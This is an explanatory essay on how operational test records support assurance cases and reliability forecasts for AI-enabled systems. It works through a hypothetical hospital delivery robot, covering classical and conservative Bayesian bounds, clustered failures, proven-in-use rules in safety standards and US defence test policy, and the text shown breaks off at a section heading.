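# Using operational test records to support assurance cases and forecast how deployed AI systems behave

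## What a test record contains and what an assurance case needs from it

An operational test record stores the outcomes of running an AI system in real or realistic use, along with the version that ran, the conditions and the amount of use. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Engineers call it a safety case when the claim concerns safety. Regulators, buyers and operators read assurance cases when they decide whether to let a system into service or keep it there, and a test record is often the most direct evidence available. It is harder to judge how well that evidence supports claims about what the system will do next, which is what the people who rely on it care about, because the record covers only the past.

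An imaginary hospital uses a wheeled robot to carry medicines and linen between wards. The robot has completed 3,000 missions, each a single trip from loading to delivery, and the log shows no hazardous failures. The operator now wants to claim fewer than one hazardous failure per 1,000 missions. Whether the log supports that claim depends partly on statistics and partly on facts about the log that cannot be calculated.

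### Operational tests, laboratory tests and benchmarks

Military testers have long formally distinguished developmental testing from operational testing. *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a National Academies study for the US Air Force, describes developmental testing as checking that a system meets its technical specification and its contract. Operational testing measures whether the system can accomplish a mission when representative personnel use it in its planned environment. Aircraft designs had to pass developmental testing before they went on to operational testing, and a design that failed either one went back to the engineers.

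A laboratory test of the delivery robot might measure its stopping distance on a clean floor with a dummy in its path. Engineers choose the speed and lighting, and they can repeat the run until they trust the measurement. In an operational test, the robot works an ordinary hospital shift, with porters who overload it and visitors who step backwards out of lifts. Nobody controls those conditions or can repeat them exactly, which makes it hard to find out why something went wrong. Operational tests are much more useful for finding out how often things go wrong.

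A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which lets people compare models. The Pentagon recently asked vendors for methods of building benchmarks with measurable tasks, clear scoring criteria, realistic scenarios and resistance to gaming (ExecutiveGov, *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness, Benchmark Proposals*). Even in a realistic benchmark, the writers choose the mix of situations. If a tenth of the images in an obstacle-detection benchmark show wheelchairs, the overall score doesn't give the failure rate in a hospital where the robot meets a wheelchair on every second trip. To estimate that rate, an assessor needs the operational profile, which is the distribution of situations the system meets in use.

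Benchmarks also tend to score a model alone. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets the US Department of Defense's procedures for operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, directs testers to evaluate the model together with the other components and the people who work alongside it. Even with an excellent obstacle detector, the robot may be dangerous if the porters have taped over a sensor because it beeps too much.

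### What goes into the record

A usable record has five kinds of entry.

| Entry | For the delivery robot | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Version and configuration | Software release, building map, speed limit, sensors | Missions by an old release count in favour of a new one |
| Conditions | Ward, hour, crowding, load, floor surface | Quiet night corridors stand in for visiting hours |
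| Exposure | Missions attempted and completed, hours, distance | Failures have no denominator |
| Outcome | Delivered, late, stopped, touched someone | Only the accidents leave a trace |
| How someone judged the outcome | Sensor trigger, porter's report or video review, and the rule applied | "No failure" may mean that nobody looked |

Exposure is the amount of use over which an assessor counts failures, such as miles, missions, hours or conversations. Selective recording can lose this information. The National Academies committee notes that some autonomous vehicles keep only the data from moments when the AI and the driver disagreed. That is sensible for retraining, but the data is little use for estimating a failure rate unless somebody also kept the total mileage, which is the denominator. The choice of unit also matters, because a claim per mission treats a trip across the corridor and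 a trip across the whole site as the same amount of use.

The last row of the table probably deserves more attention than the other four. Suppose the hospital's log draws on incident forms that porters fill in. If a robot clips a trolley when nobody is around, no one fills in a form. "No hazardous failure in 3,000 missions" then means that no porter saw, recognised and wrote down a hazardous failure. This is weaker than saying that none occurred, by an unknown amount.

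The Department of Defense's manual requires much of this. Test plans must state when, how and how often developers train the model, trace changes in its inputs and outputs through data and model versions, and separate real data from synthetic data. Testers must document unexpected outcomes in the operational environment and promptly detect data drift, which is a change over time in a system's inputs, its performance, or the relation between them. The manual also requires a test dataset that developers never see, so that good results cannot come from the model's earlier exposure to the test data.

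### Failures, claims and defeaters

A failure is any departure from what the specification requires, and a hazardous failure is one that could lead to harm. Delivering clean sheets twenty minutes late is an ordinary failure, while a robot that parks across a fire door has failed hazardously even if there is no fire that day. The operator's 3,000 missions contain no recorded hazardous failure, but they may well contain hundreds of ordinary ones. The operator should decide which kinds of failure count as hazardous before testing starts. Anyone who decides afterwards, knowing the incidents and wanting to win a contract, will be tempted to classify brushing past a patient at walking pace as an ordinary failure.

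An assurance case connects a claim to its evidence through an argument. The robot's operator might claim that the current release, in this hospital and on its usual routes, has fewer than one hazardous failure per 1,000 missions. The evidence is the record of 3,000 missions. The argument, which is the easiest part to leave out, is that those missions came from the same operational profile as the missions the claim covers, that the robot ran one release throughout, and that staff would have noticed any hazardous failure. Any of these steps may face a defeater, which is a stated reason why a claim might be false or its evidence inadequate. For example, the supplier might have changed the navigation software halfway through, or the trial might have run in August, when the outpatient clinics were half empty. An honest operator answers such objections or narrows the claim until they no longer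 apply.

D. M. Tate of the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), quoted by the National Academies committee, describes testing as the activity that "produces the evidence that completes the needed assurance arguments". On that view, someone has to know what the argument is before test logs can complete it, because logs are evidence only in relation to a specific claim. A guidebook on autonomous systems from the Department of Defense (2025) recommends assurance case arguments, along with continuous testing and runtime assurance, meaning safeguards that monitor a system while it operates.

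### Three uses of one record

An assessor can use the same test record to support a claim about the present system, detect a trend, or forecast how the system will behave. Each use requires different assumptions, and much bad reasoning about test records comes from applying the assumptions of one use to another.

A claim about the present system concerns the current robot doing its current work. It depends on four assumptions: the version stayed fixed or changed only in ways that do not affect safety, the missions were a fair sample of the operational profile, the judging caught what it should have caught, and the missions were reasonably separate trials. A robot that has driven one empty corridor 3,000 times has mostly repeated a single test. Statistical methods are needed to work out how many separate missions a given rate requires.

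Trend detection means determining whether the failure rate is rising or falling. The system can change, and the operator often wants to see the effect of the change, but the way failures are detected and recorded must stay the same. If the hospital introduces video review halfway through the year, recorded failures will probably rise even if the robot behaves exactly as before. A trend also requires events to count. If the record contains no hazardous failures, the operator has to track lesser ones, such as emergency stops, and assume that the two rates rise and fall together. That assumption can be badly wrong, because a supplier who makes the robot less cautious will reduce emergency stops and may well increase collisions.

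A forecast has to assume that conditions will stay as they were or change in a way the assessor can describe. Next year the robot may run a new release in a new wing, among agency staff who have never worked with it. Records of past missions can't justify that assumption, however many there are, so support for it has to come from elsewhere, perhaps from a freeze on updates or from monitoring that would reveal a change soon after it happened.

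The operator may mean "fewer than one per 1,000 missions" as a description of the machine on the ward today, but a hospital board deciding whether to buy forty more machines will take it as a forecast.

### Why AI makes the record matter more and work less well

Programmers write the decision logic of conventional software by hand, so an assessor can, at least in principle, compare the design with the specification. The Department of Defense notes in its manual that AI-enabled systems instead derive their logic from patterns in training data, and that the models often depend heavily on operating conditions in ways that are difficult to anticipate. Speakers repeatedly told the National Academies committee that comprehensive test requirements for such systems are hard to write. The committee adds that theory does not yet explain well the behaviour of many models on noisy or corrupted data,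 and that their failures are often brittle and counterintuitive. It also considers it certain that models in service will meet conditions missing from their training data. If nobody can check the design against a full specification, the assurance case has to rely more on observed behaviour, which is a strong reason to take operational records seriously.

The same systems are hard to keep records on, most obviously because they are retrained. In its summary, the National Academies committee lists continuous learning, which keeps changing AI systems in the field, among the differences from older systems. The committee is more careful in its chapter on requirements, where it says that most current models do not learn by themselves once in service. Developers train and test them beforehand and may retrain them later. Testers then need regression tests, which repeat earlier checks to see whether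 the new version has broken something. Occasional retraining is easier on record-keepers than continuous learning, because an assessor who knows the version numbers can split the record at each change. But each split leaves fewer recorded missions for the version now running.

Changes in the inputs are harder to spot because they don't alter any version number. The hospital can replace its trolleys with lower ones that the robot's sensors miss, while the robot's software stays the same.

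Open-ended tasks are even harder to test. A delivery can be scored by whether it arrives, but a chatbot can be asked anything, so there is no obvious unit of exposure, no complete list of situations from which to build a profile, and often no agreed right answer. The Department of Defense acknowledged this difficulty in its 2024 manual, which excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning (where a system learns by trial and reward) until test procedures for them mature. According to the War on the Rocks commentary *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, US Central Command nonetheless used Anthropic's language model Claude, through a targeting platform, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of a campaign.

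### From test events to testing through life

A single round of testing can establish little about a system that keeps changing. *Test and Evaluation as a Continuum* (Collins and Senechal, 2023), written by two senior US defence test officials, describes the customary process as a series of discrete events run first by the contractor, then by developmental testers, then by operational testers. Each event takes a lot of resources and yields limited information. Realistic mission testing comes so late that programmes discover serious problems just before fielding, when they typically lack the time and money to fix them. Collins and Senechal propose testing that informs decisions from the earliest planning through operations and sustainment.

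The National Academies committee took a similar view that year. It found no clear line between developmental and operational testing for AI and called for a "radical shift" towards continuous testing. It also wanted fielded systems to carry instruments that log changes in performance. For systems with critical missions or safety roles, it wanted a new operational test before fielding any substantive update, possibly on a digital twin, a simulated copy of the system. It expected that later versions would mostly need shorter tests than earlier ones. That is plausible for small updates, but someone still has to show that an update is small in the respects that matter.

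In 2023 the committee found no department-wide guidance on AI from the Pentagon's operational test office. Written guidance now exists. The Department of Defense manual of December 2024 requires testing to keep pace with the model's development and to continue through operations and sustainment. Programme managers must set the criteria that trigger new tests after fielding, and testers must support monitoring and the ability to return to an earlier version when performance goes wrong. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* also lists a February 2025 guidebook on developmental testing of AI-enabled systems.

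Meanwhile, there are fewer people to apply the operational rules. Figures in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, add up to 89 civilian posts in the operational test office in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 the following January. The office's oversight list fell from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, although some of the removals reflect completed tests and cancelled programmes, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The order behind the staff cuts also ended contractor support within seven days. That matters for records because the office has relied on a data repository managed by a contractor, IDA. GAO raises the question of whether the department should develop its own.

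According to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 favours "continuous field experimentation" with feedback in days, which is a sort of testing through life. But the strategy also counts test and evaluation among the "blockers" that a monthly board can waive where statute does not require them. Quick feedback from users is useful, but it will not support a failure rate unless somebody also logs the exposure and judges outcomes by a fixed rule. The written rules may change again soon, since GAO reported that, as of March 2026, the department planned to revise its weapon-system test policies by the end of the year.

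## How much failure-free operation supports a claim

The hospital robot's operator wants to use 3,000 missions without a hazardous failure to support a claim of fewer than one such failure per 1,000 missions. If the log is sound, a short calculation shows whether that record is enough. The result depends heavily on what people had reason to believe about the robot before its first mission.

### The classical bound

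Let p be the probability of a hazardous failure on any one mission. The calculation assumes that p never changes and that missions are independent, so that a failure on one mission makes a failure on the next neither more nor less likely. The robot then completes one mission safely with probability 1 − p, and n in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. At p = 0.01 it has practically no chance of 3,000 clean missions, while at p = 0.0001 its chance is about 74%. Statisticians look for the value in between at which so long a clean run would be a one-in-twenty event:

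(1 − p)^n = 0.05

The solution is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is very close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With n = 3,000, p is just under 0.001, so the operator can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below one hazardous failure per 1,000 missions. About five fewer missions would have been enough to support this claim.

"95% confidence" means that a robot with a failure rate of 0.001 or worse would produce a log this clean at most 5% of the time. People often misread it as a 95% probability that this robot's rate is below 0.001. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) describes the classical figure as a measure of how far the test challenges an unreliable system. To get a probability that this particular robot is good enough, an assessor needs a starting belief about it, which the classical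 method doesn't use.

A single failure increases the number of missions needed to support a claim. The assessor has to add the chance of exactly one failure to the chance of none, and solve (1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n−1) = 0.05 for n. For p = 0.001, n is about 4,740 missions. If the robot pins a visitor against a wall on mission 2,999, the operator needs roughly 1,740 more failure-free missions before making the same claim.

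### Forecasting the next 3,000 missions

To estimate how likely next year is to be as free of failures as this one, the hospital board needs a prior, because a bound on p isn't enough. A prior expresses, as probabilities, what an assessor believes about the failure rate before seeing the test results. Assessors who claim to know nothing often choose the uniform prior, which treats every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

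Averaged over a uniform prior on p, the probability of n clean missions is 1/(n + 1). To find the chance that the next m missions will be clean given that the last n were, the assessor divides the probability of n + m clean missions by the probability of n. The result is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). For 3,000 past missions and 3,000 future ones, the chance is 3,001/6,001, or about one half.

A year without failures gives only an even chance of another, which is consistent with the classical bound. A robot that fails once per 1,000 missions will have three failures in 3,000 missions on average, so 3,000 missions without a failure are only just enough to make that rate look unlikely. The forecast for a fleet is much worse. If forty new robots share the old one's failure rate and each runs 3,000 missions, the chance that none of them fails hazardously is 3,001/123,001, or about 2.4%, which is a good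 reason to introduce them in stages.

The same formula shows how to treat a failure that has since been fixed. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, consider an assessor with a uniform prior who wants a 99% chance that the next 46 uses will be clean. This takes 4,602 clean uses, or 9,229 uses in total if one fails. If the supplier repairs the fault, discards the record and starts again from zero, it needs only another 4,602 clean uses. Keeping the failure in the record always requires more further uses than that. Salako and Muhammad credit the general point to Littlewood and Wright, who showed in 1997 that counting the failure and assuming the repair changed nothing is more conservative than starting again.

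### Why testing alone cannot show very low rates

Engineers ran into the limits of this arithmetic when they began using software to control aircraft. The most quoted requirement for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that this requirement is not excessive. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years has about a one-in-ten chance of such a failure from a single system, and an airliner has many critical systems.

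Littlewood and Strigini then asked how much the best possible test result, one with no failures, could show. They counted hours instead of missions. After t₀ hours without a failure, an observer who started with no knowledge of the system's reliability should assign a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) to another t hours without one. If t equals t₀, that probability is one half, however long the test was. The observer would therefore need to see a billion failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years, before giving even odds to another billion.

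A strong prior can shorten the test, but only if it provides most of the support for the claim. In one example, an assessor who wants a median time to failure of a million hours but will test for only a thousand essentially has to believe in the million hours before the test begins.

Littlewood and Strigini considered other evidence that might support the belief and found each kind too weak. A developer's past success helps less than people expect. If a method has worked n times out of n, and the assessor began with no opinion of it, the probability that it works next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so ten successes in a row still leave a one in twelve chance of missing the target. Mathematical proofs apply to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. Several kinds of evidence together give more support than any one of them, but not enough to close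 a gap of several orders of magnitude.

The same year, Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* by considering life testing, in which engineers run copies of a system until some of them fail. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission, the average wait for one failure is about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years. Running 10,000 copies at once cuts the wait to 114 years, but a single failure is too little data for a good estimate.

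At the time, some engineers hoped to avoid the problem by having separate teams write several versions of a program and combining the outputs by vote. If the versions fail independently, an assessor can multiply two modest failure rates to get a tiny rate of joint failure. Butler and Finelli showed that feasible tests cannot establish this independence. Suppose each version fails once per 100,000 hours. Independence implies that two will fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If the true figure is once in 10 million hours, a century of testing will most likely show no joint failure, and the engineers will overstate the system's reliability about a thousandfold. In the best-known experiment on the question, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would produce. Littlewood and Strigini suggest a plausible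 reason, that some inputs are hard for everybody.

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive few inputs in service and can be tested quickly on each one. A flight controller that takes ten inputs a second needs the full 1.14 million years of testing. A system that takes one input a day, at a tenth of a second per test, needs about 16 months. They doubted that many systems would benefit, since systems with infrequent inputs usually take longer to process each one, and somebody has to check whether each answer was right. An emergency shutdown system that rarely has to act is probably closer to this exception than any system that steers.

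These arguments have lasted. The international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing but, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, it also recognises that such techniques can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. The claim made for the robot, one failure per 1,000 missions, is far less demanding, and an ordinary hospital can test it in a reasonable time.

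Self-driving cars fall between the robot and the airliner. Kalra and Paddock applied the classical bound to them in a 2016 study for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. According to Zhao and colleagues' account of the study, human drivers in the United States had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. Self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that they do at least as well. That distance is 3 divided by the human rate. When Zhao and colleagues wrote in 2020, the robotaxi company Waymo had driven a little over 20 million autonomous miles on public roads.

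The figure of 275 million miles depends on the same assumptions as the robot's 3,000 missions. Each mile has to be independent of the others, and the fatality rate has to stay constant, so neither the software nor the driving conditions can change in any way that matters to safety. But makers update their cars all the time. As a partial defence, Zhao and colleagues suggest that a simple safety subsystem that does not learn might keep the overall rate low and steady while the learned software changes, though they call this only a first approximation. The calculation also leaves out anything that engineers learned before the car reached the road.

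### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bayesian methods can give that credit, but they usually require a complete prior, with a probability for every possible failure rate. Nobody has beliefs that detailed about a delivery robot, so assessors tend to pick a mathematically convenient curve, which brings in assumptions they never meant to make. When the data contain few or no failures, those assumptions can largely determine the result.

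Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) uses only the prior beliefs that the assessor can defend. In Zhao and colleagues' version, the assessor states that the failure rate has probability θ of being at or below an engineering goal, ε, and that it cannot be below some very small floor, because a tyre can burst or a motor can seize however good the software is. Infinitely many prior distributions fit those two statements. CBI finds the one that gives the lowest confidence in the claim, given the test results, and reports that confidence.

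Suppose the claim is that the failure rate is at most b, where b is larger than ε, and the test produced no failures. We can then derive the least favourable prior in two steps.

The assessor assigns probability θ to the failure rate being between the floor and the goal, ε. Failure-free missions are more likely when the failure rate is low, so they strengthen this belief least if all of that probability is at ε, the highest rate in the range.

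The remaining probability, 1 − θ, lies above the goal. Any of it between ε and b would support the claim, so the worst case puts none there. Clean missions are stronger evidence against higher rates, so the worst case puts all of the remaining probability at b, or strictly speaking just above it.

Only two possible robots are left, a good one exactly at the goal and a bad one that just misses the claim. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability that the robot is the good one after n clean missions:

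confidence = θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n]

Zhao and colleagues prove that no prior consistent with the two statements gives a lower figure. They first reduce any such prior to an equivalent one with three points, then show that removing the middle point always lowers the confidence, and finally move the remaining two points to where the confidence is lowest.

If the robot's goal is one hazardous failure per 10,000 missions (ε = 0.0001) and the claim is still one per 1,000 (b = 0.001), each clean mission multiplies the odds that the robot meets the goal by (1 − ε)/(1 − b), or about 1.0009. An assessor who starts with 90% confidence in the goal has odds of 9 to 1 and needs 19 to 1 for 95% confidence. That takes about 830 clean missions, though other starting points give very different answers.

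| Prior confidence in the goal | Clean missions needed for 95% confidence in the claim | Confidence after 3,000 clean missions |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | about 830 | 99% |
| 50% | about 3,270 | 94% |
| 10% | about 5,710 | 62% |

At 2,995 missions, the classical bound matches the CBI result for an assessor with about 56% prior confidence. For an assessor with less prior confidence, the operator's log is not enough under CBI to support the claim that the classical method allows.

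Zhao and colleagues ran the same calculation for self-driving cars, with the goal of being 100 times safer than human drivers. An assessor who is 90% confident beforehand that the car meets that goal needs 69 million fatality-free miles, about a quarter of the RAND figure, to claim that it is as safe as a human driver. An assessor who is only 10% confident needs 476 million. For vehicles in restricted industrial or agricultural settings, where the goal and the claim can be as modest as the robot's, a strong prior brings the requirement below 1,000 miles.

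This prior cannot support a claim stricter than the goal. The assessor said only that the failure rate is probably at or below 0.0001, which allows a rate of exactly 0.0001. The worst-case prior therefore gives a claim of 0.00005 zero probability, and no number of clean missions can raise it. Claims slightly weaker than the goal can be supported, but they can take many more missions than the classical method requires. At 90% prior confidence, a claim of 0.00011 takes about 74,700 clean missions, against about 27,200 by the classical method, because the good robot and the bad one now fail at almost the same rate. An assessor who wants to make a stricter claim needs separate evidence for a stricter goal.

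### What one failure costs

With no failures, the worst case places the good robot exactly at the goal. After a failure, the worst case may instead place it at the floor, the opposite end of the permitted range. This is because a nearly perfect robot would hardly ever fail, so seeing a failure reduces belief in near-perfection the most.

Suppose the floor on the robot's failure rate is one per million missions. With 90% prior confidence, the operator needs about 7,660 missions in total if one fails, compared with 830 if none do. If the floor is one per billion, the requirement with one failure rises to about 14,560. The lower floor makes the test longer because a failure is harder to reconcile with the possibility that the robot might be practically flawless.

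For cars, the choice of method can change the required distance by billions of miles. Zhao and colleagues consider a claim of about four fatalities per billion miles, which is better than the human rate. Supporting that claim after a single fatality takes 1.15 billion miles with a uniform prior and 3.88 billion with conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) at 90% prior confidence. For a claim 20% better than human drivers, with 43 fatalities recorded, the figures are 6.4 billion and 79 billion. No maker can drive that far before launch, so the method hardly matters for a decision.

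They also considered a company that has a fatality after driving a long way without one. The company blames bad luck and asks to keep driving until it can make its old claim again. As the earlier clean record grows, the extra distance needed approaches 1/ε, which is about 9 billion miles for the car and would be 10,000 missions for the robot.

### Each question has its own worst case

The two-point prior above is the worst case when the question is how confident an assessor can be that the failure rate is below b. Zhao and colleagues show that reusing it for other questions, on the assumption that a pessimistic prior must be safe, can produce unjustified optimism.

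If the assessor wants the expected failure rate, the possible rates are averaged, weighted by their probabilities. A bad robot now raises this average most when its failure rate is well above b, but not so high that the clean missions rule it out. After 100 clean missions with 90% prior confidence, the worst case is a bad robot that fails about once per 100 missions, which gives an expected rate of 0.00049. Reusing the earlier prior, with the bad robot at one failure per 1,000 missions, gives 0.00018, which makes the robot look more than twice as safe.

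An assessor can also make the opposite mistake, which is just as bad, by using the worst prior for the expected rate to find the confidence in the claim. 100 clean missions then appear to give 96% confidence, when the true worst case is 91%. A hundred missions are fairly likely to expose a robot that fails once in 100 missions, but very unlikely to expose one that fails once in 1,000. An operator who made this mistake would declare success after 100 missions, when the sound calculation requires 830.

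The board's forecast has another worst case, of the kind Salako and Muhammad worked out. After 3,000 clean missions, an assessor with 90% prior confidence in the goal can give the next 3,000 at least a 72% chance of being clean. With 10% prior confidence, the minimum is 36%. Neither minimum could exceed 74% however long the record, because even a robot exactly at its goal has a one-in-four chance of failing at least once in 3,000 missions. In Salako and Muhammad's own example, the assessor keeps only how much probability the uniform prior gives to each of three ranges of failure rate: below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000. The number of clean uses needed then rises from 4,602 to 46,861. They describe the method's conservatism as "relative, not absolute", meaning it depends on the question, the data, the statistical model and the assessor's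 stated beliefs.

### Are the missions separate trials?

Every calculation so far has assumed that missions are independent, but real failures often cluster. A wet floor lasts all morning, and a misplaced trolley blocks every robot that passes until somebody moves it. Zhao and colleagues accept independence as a tolerable approximation in many practical settings, but two of them later examined how much the results depend on it.

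In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) used a model with one extra parameter, the probability that one failure is followed by another. The trials are independent if this probability equals the ordinary failure rate, but if it is higher, both failures and successes come in runs.

Whether failures cluster makes a large difference for the robot. Suppose it fails on one mission in 500, twice the rate the operator wants to rule out. If missions are independent, the chance of 3,000 missions without a failure is about 0.25%. Now suppose each failure has a 90% chance of leading straight to another. Failures then arrive in runs of ten on average, with only one new run per 5,000 missions, and the chance of a clean log is about 55%. The robot's long-run failure rate is the same in both cases, but in the second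 the clean log is very weak evidence of it.

An assessor rarely knows how strong the clustering is, so Salako and Zhao allow for doubt about it. They use the example of the protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, with a target of no more than one failure per 10,000 demands. They assumed the assessor had a 5% belief that successive tests were positively correlated and a 5% belief that they were negatively correlated, so that failures and successes tended to alternate. The worst-case confidence at first rose with each clean test, much as it would if the tests were independent. With more clean tests, it levelled off and then fell towards zero.

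Surprisingly, good results can destroy confidence in a system. A sound system has a small chance of failing each test, so a perfect record becomes less likely with every test added. At one failure per 10,000, the chance of 30,000 clean tests is only about 5%. If the tests are completely correlated, a bad system that passes the first one passes them all, so its chance of a perfect record doesn't fall as the record grows. Salako and Zhao note that a system somewhat worse than the target could pass every test with a probability of up to 0.9999. A long enough perfect record therefore becomes some evidence that the tests could never have caught a failure, perhaps because they were too easy or because whatever judged the outcomes was broken.

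Trials are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) if they are independent and all have the same probability of failure. In some cases, doubting that trials are i.i.d. made little difference to the results. Doubts about negative correlation had no visible effect in the examples, and with greater prior confidence in the system, the worst-case figure stayed close to the i.i.d. figure for longer. Preliminary results also suggest that the two figures agree much better when the assessor gives some probability to the software having no faults, since a faultless system would also produce a perfect record. The model links each trial only to its neighbour and cannot represent seasonal patterns or software updates.

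The hospital needs to find out how many different situations the 3,000 missions contained. Ordinary failures offer a rough check because there are enough of them to show a pattern. If late deliveries cluster on particular mornings or in one corridor, hazardous failures may well do the same, and the operator has fewer than 3,000 independent trials.

### The objection that everything rests on the prior

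For the robot, changing one number supplied by the assessor raises the requirement from 830 missions to 5,710. A supplier who wants to finish testing sooner has an obvious reason to set that number at 90%. Critics can fairly ask what the statistics add if the assessor's number largely determines the answer.

Part of the reply is that supposedly neutral methods also contain strong beliefs. The uniform prior gives only one chance in 1,000 that the robot's failure rate is below 0.001, and an even chance that it fails on most of its missions. No hospital would admit a robot it believed was that unreliable. Yet Zhao and colleagues found that the uniform prior gives almost exactly the same mileage as the classical bound, which avoids a prior only because it doesn't give the probability that the claim is true. CBI at least makes the belief explicit, so others can challenge it. A sceptic can ask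 for the evidence behind the 90%, or rerun the formula with 50% and check whether the claim still holds.

I think that reply is right but incomplete, because it doesn't explain what would justify the 90%. The developer's track record could. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, eight successes out of eight give 9/10, so a supplier whose last eight robots all met the goal could claim a 90% chance that the ninth will too. But by the classical method, showing that a single robot meets a goal of one failure per 10,000 missions takes about 30,000 missions without a failure. Unless the earlier robots have already been in service for years, the supplier would have to run about 240,000 missions to save about 2,200.

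Zhao and colleagues are more hopeful about simple safeguards. A pressure-sensitive bumper that cuts the motor does not learn, and engineers can verify it by conventional methods and draw on the history of similar devices. That could justify a strong prior about collisions. The prior would not cover the hazard of a robot parking across a fire door, so the operator would need either a separate argument for that hazard or a much longer test. Salako and Muhammad still list how best to turn such mixed evidence into a partial prior as a problem that needs more work.

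## Carrying a record over to a new version or a new place

The hospital's 3,000 clean missions all come from one release of the robot's software on one set of wards. The supplier may retrain the obstacle detector, or the hospital may send the robot into a new outpatient wing. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) says that in such cases assessors tend to count all of the old record or none of it. Counting all of it risks an overconfident claim, while counting none throws away information and makes the operator collect expensive evidence again.

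### Why a record belongs to one version and one profile

A failure rate depends on how often each situation arises and how likely the robot is to fail in it. If situation 1 makes up a share q₁ of all missions and the robot fails in it with probability f₁, and so on for the other situations, the overall rate is

p = q₁f₁ + q₂f₂ + q₃f₃ + …

The overall probability of failure depends on how often each kind of mission comes up, which changes in a new place, and on how likely the system is to fail at each kind, which changes with a new release. The log of 3,000 missions without a failure therefore limits that overall probability only for the old release on the old wards.

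That limit can weaken quickly. Suppose crowded corridors made up 14% of the old missions and will make up 30% of missions in the new wing. A log with no failures doesn't show where the robot is likely to fail, so a cautious operator has to allow for the possibility that all its failures happen in crowds. The failure rate would then rise by a factor of 30/14, or about 2.1, and a limit of one failure per 1,000 missions would weaken to about one per 470. In general, the limit weakens by the largest factor by which any situation becomes more common. If the new wing has glass partitions and the old wards had none, the record puts no limit on the rate of failures in front of glass.

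### Proven in use

Safety standards let manufacturers rely on past service under certain conditions, and call the products that qualify "proven in use". IEC 61508 offers this route for items that were not developed to the standard but have a long operating history. ISO 26262, the corresponding standard for road vehicles, has a similar provision. *The Math Behind Proven in Use*, a blog post by the chipmaker Analog Devices, explains that both standards take their required hours from the classical bound. To show a rate below one dangerous failure per 10 million hours, IEC 61508 requires 30 million failure-free hours at 95% confidence or 46 million at 99%. ISO 26262 requires only 70% confidence, which lowers the figure to 12 million hours but gives a car part exactly at the limit a 30% chance of passing.

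The robot's record is far too short to show that it meets any of the four safety levels in IEC 61508. For systems that run continuously, the lowest level allows up to one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours. In *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) give 300,000 failure-free hours as the history needed to show that rate with 95% confidence. The robot has run for 1,500 hours, at half an hour per mission.

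Recorded operating hours count as evidence for a new use only if it resembles the old one. Analog Devices notes that the hardware part of IEC 61508 requires an impact analysis of any differences between the two environments but does not specify which differences matter. For software, the 2010 edition accepts a "sufficiently similar" use. In *Assessing Critical SW as "Proven in Use"*, Ladkin (2013) considers this test too loose. In the worked example for cars published by ISO (2012), a change analysis also comes before the target values.

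Ladkin illustrates his objection with an invented case. A manufacturer has 100 temperature sensors in service, with over half a million clean hours on the current software. In their current plants, extreme heat and corrosive air are rare, and whenever they occur the operators shut the plant down, which restarts the software. A new customer's plant reaches those extremes for a few hours every day. These conditions are within the sensor's specification, so an assessor accepts the two uses as similar. The manufacturer has also had to adopt new peripheral chips, which run the old instructions identically but raise more error signals in harsh conditions. Sometimes four errors arrive at once. The software can log that twice, but the third time a memory buffer overflows and crashes the software. The sensor now fails dangerously about once a fortnight, although its safety level allows only one failure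 in about ten years.

Aviation authorities ask similar questions but don't set a fixed number of hours. DO-178B, a guideline for airborne software, accepts "product service history" as an alternative way to meet some of its objectives. In *Software Service History Handbook*, Ferrell and Ferrell (2002) say such an argument depends on configuration control, effective problem reporting, the maturity of the software, the relevance of the old environment, the actual error rates and the impact of modifications. A committee subgroup tried to set minimum durations for software of different criticality but could not agree. The proposals drew on software reliability statistics, which some people did not consider a mature field.

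In *Final Report for Software Service History and Airborne Electronic Hardware Service Experience*, Mutuel, Bayle and Aime (2016) later turned the guidance in the successor document, DO-178C, into decision diagrams. An applicant has to check part numbers, external connections, operating modes, and the range and rate of incoming data. Most paths end with the applicant discarding the service history. Mutuel and colleagues also proposed a less demanding method that evaluates the system as a whole and sets a minimum period of service.

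### Why a retrained model rarely qualifies

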